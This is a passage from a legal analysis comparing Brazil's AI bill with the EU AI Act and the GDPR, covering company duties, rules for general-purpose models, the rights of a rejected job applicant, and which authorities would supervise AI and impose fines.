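| Documentation | Developer records its governance measures and the system's operation; deployer documents tests and the degree of human oversight | Developer writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logs; deployer keeps the logs for at least six months |
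| Bias | Developer and deployer take preventive measures; deployer also checks results for discrimination | Developer examines its data for bias; deployer ensures that input data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Required unless impossible or disproportionately difficult, in which case effective alternatives must replace it | Developer designs the system for oversight; deployer assigns competent people to it |
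| Serious incidents | Developer, distributor or deployer reports to the sector authority | Developer reports to the national authority, generally within 15 days; deployer alerts the developer |
| Distribution | Distributor checks compliance before the system circulates | Distributor checks the safety marking, declaration and instructions |

The Brazilian duties are less definite than they appear in the table. Companies only have to make "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art, and sector authorities may relax or waive many requirements. Companies do not have to report incidents until the sector authority has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious. The EU rules for developers are more detailed and require a risk management system, a quality management system and a formal conformity assessment before sale.

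Campos's proposed pool for start-ups would have covered preliminary reports, but the bill's main expense is now the full impact assessment. Regulators may simplify this assessment for certain types of company, though that would help only once they have written the rules. Frazão disputes that small firms gain from less regulation, arguing that unclear rules favour large companies, which can afford to change their business when the law arrives. She also thinks responsible companies already do most of what the high-risk rules require. If so, the extra cost should be modest for them, but it could be higher for a two-person start-up that does good work without documenting it.

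### Filtering job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that scores job applications and passes the top fifty to its recruiters. The program is high-risk under Article 14 of Brazil's bill, which lists the screening and filtering of candidates. The exemption does not apply because the score influences who gets the job. A program that only converted applications into a common format would probably be exempt.

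Annex III also lists filtering applications, so the program is high-risk in the EU too. Its developer could not use the Article 6(3) exemption, because scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling.

In Brazil, the developer would have to test the program, take measures against bias, keep records and give the chain enough information to interpret the scores. The developer would also write an impact assessment and share it with the sector authority. A distributor would check compliance before delivering the program. The chain would document its own tests and human oversight, and check whether it is rejecting candidates in a discriminatory way.

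It is unclear whether the chain must also write an impact assessment. Article 25 imposes the duty on a developer or deployer that puts a system into circulation on the market, and the chain only uses the program. But deployers rarely put systems on the market, so the word "deployer" would have almost no effect if read literally. The Chamber could resolve this with a small change of wording.

The EU AI Act places most of the work on the developer. Before selling the program, the developer must itself check that it meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE marking that EU law uses for product safety, and register the program. The chain must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the program and tell applicants that it is being used. The Act does not require the chain, as a private retailer, to write a fundamental rights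 impact assessment.

If the chain instead set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably take on the developer's duties under both laws. In Brazil, a deployer that changes a system's purpose counts as its developer. Several senators tried to delete this rule, but Gomes kept it because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

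A chatbot of this kind runs on a general-purpose model, which is hard to classify by use. Both laws therefore add separate rules for such models, with heavier duties for those that pose systemic risk.

The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Computing power is easy to measure but only an indirect sign of danger, since a smaller model may have equally dangerous abilities. Brazil's bill sets no compute threshold and defines systemic risk as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system that significantly affects fundamental rights, so a developer cannot know whether it is covered until regulators clarify the definition.

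All developers of general-purpose models in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also supply technical documentation, although many free and open-source models are exempt. Developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

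Brazil's bill requires every developer of a general-purpose or generative system to carry out the preliminary assessment. If the system poses systemic risk, the developer must also document its tests and the risks it could not remove, summarise the training data and design the system to use less energy. These duties apply to open-source systems too. Developers of generative AI must take steps against foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and the environment even if their systems pose no systemic risk. If they let other companies build on their systems, they must cooperate with those companies to reduce risks.

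### Counting the obligations

Brazilian critics often call the bill more burdensome than its European model. The best-known figures come from ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia*, which counts 57 obligations on developing, distributing and using AI in the bill and 39 in the EU Act. Of the EU Act's 39 obligations, 38 apply to developers and 12 to distributors, while 35 of the bill's 57 apply to developers, distributors and deployers alike. This supports the view that Brazil spreads obligations more widely along the supply chain.

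The totals are much weaker evidence of burden. The count dates from 2024 and covers the version then before the Senate, which Gomes had last revised in July, so it predates the 28 November version. According to Zanatta and Rielli, that later version moved away from stricter duties for high-risk uses. A raw count also gives a short notice to customers the same weight as a full conformity assessment. ITS Rio argues that the EU Act makes sense only together with the EU's other digital laws, such as the GDPR and product safety rules. By that reasoning, counting the Act's duties alone understates what a company in Europe has to do.

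## Rights of affected persons and the supervisory authority

A company's duties help a rejected job applicant only if she can find out that AI was involved and get someone to enforce the rules. Brazil's bill devotes a chapter to rights for people in her position. The EU Act gives them far fewer rights, largely because the GDPR already provides some of the same protections.

### What the Brazilian bill gives affected people

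The bill gives rights to any person or group that an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. A job applicant therefore has these rights even if only the employer uses the system.

Article 5 of Gomes's substitute applies whatever the level of risk. It gives people three rights:

- to know, free of charge and in terms they can easily understand, that they are interacting with AI, unless the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence;
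- to privacy and data protection, mainly as the LGPD already defines them;
- to be free from unlawful or abusive discrimination, and to have such bias corrected.

The first right is weak when people don't see the system. It covers "interactions", and someone whose CV passes through a filter may not be interacting with it. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), commenting on a guide for Brazilian users of AI, observed that people refused a job by an employment platform cannot always tell that an automated system made the decision. Article 9 helps by requiring companies to explain how people can exercise their rights against high-risk systems, but a company that wrongly thinks its system is not high-risk will not provide this explanation.

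Article 5 also requires systems intended for vulnerable groups to use plain language suited to their age and cognitive capacity. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rol de Direitos* (2025) proposes extending this to every system that affects such groups. The extension would cover, for example, a benefits system that serves the general public but decides the claims of many elderly people.

Under Article 6, a person affected by a high-risk system may also contest a decision, recommendation or prediction and request an explanation and a review of it. She also has a right to human review of decisions, "taking into account" the context, the risk and the state of the art. Companies could use that phrase to argue that human review is impractical. Public bodies and companies that run public services would find this harder to argue, because Article 23 requires a competent official to provide the explanation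 and review when their high-risk systems significantly affect someone.

The explanation must be free, in plain language and provided within a reasonable time. It may leave out trade secrets. Regulators will set the deadlines and may simplify the procedure for small companies. The substitute gives this task to the coordinating authority, but CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, says the current text gives it to the sector authorities.

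Article 17 makes developers, distributors and deployers all responsible for respecting people's rights, but the bill does not settle which of them has to answer when a person exercises those rights. Article 10 leaves the authority to issue guidelines on how to exercise them against each company. The deployer is the obvious one to approach first because it is usually the only company the person knows, and it can ask the developer for information it lacks.

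Some senators tried to narrow these rights. An amendment by Mecias de Jesus would have made the rights of people affected by high-risk systems subject to tests such as technical feasibility and usefulness, but Gomes rejected it. According to a 2024 report published by the Senado Federal, Carlos Viana and Marcos Pontes sought to remove or limit the right to petition authorities and courts. That right remained in Article 11, which also allows collective lawsuits.

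Article 37 may matter more in court than any of the rights above. It requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove her case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Caitlin Mulholland warned in 2022 that victims would struggle to prove fault because an opaque system can hide the reasons for its output.

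### What Europeans can demand

The EU Act gives individuals a right to complain and a right to an explanation, the two subjects of Hornung's *Direitos do indivíduo no Regulamento da IA* (2025). Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation.

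Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

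Article 22 of the GDPR gives Europeans a right to human review by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

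The EU's Court of Justice has read these rules broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, it held that a person may demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

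### The rejected applicant

The supermarket chain's program scores applications and passes the top fifty to recruiters. The table shows what a rejected applicant could demand.

| Demand | Brazilian bill | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That she is interacting with AI, and how to exercise her rights | That the chain uses a high-risk system on applicants | That a solely automated decision takes place, and its logic |
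| Explanation | Of the decision, recommendation or prediction | Of the program's role and the main elements of the decision | Of how the program used her data in a solely automated decision |
| Human review | Yes, subject to context, risk and the state of the art | No | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| Complaint | To the competent authority | To the market surveillance authority | To the data protection authority |

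Her legal position in Europe depends on where the program ranked her. If she came 400th, no recruiter saw her application, so she can argue that the decision was solely automated and demand human review under the GDPR. If she came 30th and a recruiter read her file before rejecting her, that argument is much weaker. She could still ask for an explanation under the AI Act, because the chain used the score in its decision.

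Brazil's bill treats the two cases more alike because the rights it grants also cover recommendations and predictions. This improves on current Brazilian law, since Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request review only of decisions based solely on automated processing and does not guarantee a human reviewer. Congress tried to restore that guarantee in 2019, but the president vetoed it.

None of these laws entitles a rejected applicant to the job, and a human reviewer may confirm the rejection. The explanation could be more useful as evidence. If it showed that the program marks applicants down for gaps in employment, a woman who had taken time off to care for a child could argue that an apparently neutral criterion put her at a disadvantage. The bill's definition of indirect discrimination covers such criteria if they are unlawful or abusive.

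### Whether the rights make the bill distinctively Brazilian

In a volume Mendes edited with Campos, Laura Schertel Mendes and Beatriz Kira argue that the drafters of Brazil's AI bill studied the European debate and made their own choices rather than simply copying the EU Act. They think this learning better explains the bill than the "Brussels Effect", in which the EU's large market leads companies to adopt its rules worldwide and encourages other countries to pass similar laws. The commission of jurists consulted more than 50 experts and received 102 written contributions.

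They present the rights chapter as one of those choices. They argue that Brazilian regulation starts from constitutional rights and that people facing automated decisions need something like due process. They also cite a study finding that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black.

The argument is weaker for the substitute the Senate approved in December than for the April 2024 draft they analyse. Under that draft, a person could ask about the system's logic, how far it contributed to the decision, the data and their source, and the criteria and their weights. The substitute requires only "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the details to regulation. It also drops the draft's requirement that public bodies consult the public before adopting a high-risk system.

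Mendes and Kira acknowledge that many of the rights already exist in the LGPD, which borrowed heavily from the GDPR. Comparing the bill only with the EU Act makes Brazil look more original than it is, because Europe put many of the corresponding rights in the GDPR. The bill does go further by protecting groups and covering recommendations that a human later acts on. Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, is also defending a design she helped create.

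Campos starts with the official who does not know enough to protect people, whereas Mendes and Kira start with the person who needs protection. But their defence of Brazil's supervisory system also rests partly on what regulators know. They argue that sector regulators understand their markets but may have less experience in protecting fundamental rights, so a central body with that experience should coordinate them. Mendes and Kira want to combine the expertise of public bodies, while Campos also wants the state to learn from companies.

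Individual rights could also help with the problem Campos describes, although this is an inference from his theory. An authority that receives thousands of complaints about rejected applications would learn which programs go wrong without relying on the companies' own accounts.

### How the SIA would work

The SIA would consist of the ANPD as coordinator, the sector authorities, a council for cooperation between regulators (CRIA), and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). The federal executive would decide which bodies belong to the SIA.

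The ANPD would issue general rules, some of them binding and written with the other members. Sector authorities, such as Anatel for telecommunications, would write and enforce specific rules in their own fields. Where a sector has no regulator, the ANPD would have full power to regulate, inspect and punish. Two senators wanted to delete this power because they thought it duplicated other provisions and concentrated too much authority in one body. Gomes kept it but clarified that it applies only where no sector regulator exists. The supermarket applicant's case would probably go to the ANPD, unless the executive names a labour authority for recruitment.

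The bill does not clearly say who decides when the ANPD and a sector regulator disagree. The ANPD coordinates the other regulators but is not their superior. Sector regulators prevail on the technical aspects of AI in their markets, but their specific rules must follow the ANPD's general ones. If the ANPD wanted every lender to explain credit refusals in detail and the Central Bank thought this would help fraudsters, each could claim authority over the question. They could negotiate in the CRIA or sign a regulatory agreement, but if that failed, the dispute might well go to court.

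The draft Campos praised included self-regulatory bodies and certifiers as members of the SIA. Article 45 of the December substitute does not name them, although Brasil de Fato still listed self-regulatory entities as members. Gomes also refused to give business confederations seats, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors of society. Private bodies could still write codes and certify systems.

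### Supervision and fines in the EU

The EU divides supervision between national authorities and the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including the one in the applicant's case. For banks, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so their developers do not face 27 separate regulators. The Office also supervises a system built on such a model if the same company developed both.

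The EU has a clearer way to settle some disputes between authorities. If one country's authority restricts a system and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. Brazil would instead face conflicts between authorities in the same country, which the EU leaves to its member states to resolve. Several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities.

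The Brazilian bill limits a fine to R$50 million per infringement and, for companies, to 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil. The EU Act allows up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. The higher figure is the limit, except for small and medium-sized firms, where the lower one applies. The Brazilian fine might be too small to deter a multinational.

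Brazilian regulators could also impose warnings, suspension and bans on processing data, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary of the Senate's text. An order to stop using a profitable system could cost a large company far more than R$50 million. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have barred multiple penalties for the same conduct, so a company may face more than one.

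### Who should supervise AI in Brazil

The argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is that they already know the field. Bruno Magrani of Zetta told the 2022 hearing that the Central Bank already inspected and audited the firms it authorised and had rules on risk management and cybersecurity. At the same hearing, James Görgen of the Ministry of Economy warned that scattered rules could conflict and leave some areas without supervision, so the state also needed a common framework. He mentioned a hybrid model as one possibility.

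In its 2024 comments on Gomes's April draft, the ANPD supported a hybrid model and called itself the most suitable body to lead it. The ANPD was an interested party, but its data protection work does give it experience with individual rights across the whole economy. CGI.br also supports choosing the ANPD. Mendes and Kira agree that the ANPD could do the job but say it would need considerable investment in its capacity and autonomy. In September 2025, Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian AI researcher, asked deputies to revise the division of tasks in the supervision chapter, according to slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados.

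The ANPD has since become stronger. It began as part of the president's office and gained separate legal status in 2022. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency with its own career staff, and Congress made the change permanent in early 2026. Its name changed from Autoridade to Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, with the same initials. The new status partly addresses the objection about independence. It is still unclear whether the agency has enough people who can test a medical system or a hiring program, and the agency is now also responsible for the new law protecting children online.

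A new agency could recruit AI specialists from the start and would not have to fit AI supervision around data protection work. But it would take years to build and would still need the sector regulators' knowledge. Campos does not say in his known statements which body should supervise AI, but his theory suggests he would want one that can obtain technical knowledge from companies and check it independently.

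The constitution complicates the choice of the ANPD as coordinator. Article 61 reserves to the president the power to propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and the Supreme Court's case law extends this to laws that assign them duties. PL 2338 came from a senator. Its April 2024 draft left the executive to designate the coordinator, but the later text names the ANPD and gives it a long list of tasks. Supporters can argue that the agency already exists and already oversees automated decisions that use personal data, but this argument does not cover AI systems that use no personal data. The president's signature on the final law would not cure a violation of Article 61.

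A separate bill on AI governance, PL 6.237/2025, appears to be the government's answer. CGI.br has asked for a place on the regulatory committee that the bill would create. This committee shares the initials CRIA with the Senate's council, but it has a different name and also covers innovation. Congress would have to reconcile the two structures. If it passed PL 2338 without a valid governance law, people could still claim their rights in court, but the ANPD's power to set deadlines, issue guidelines and impose fines could be challenged.
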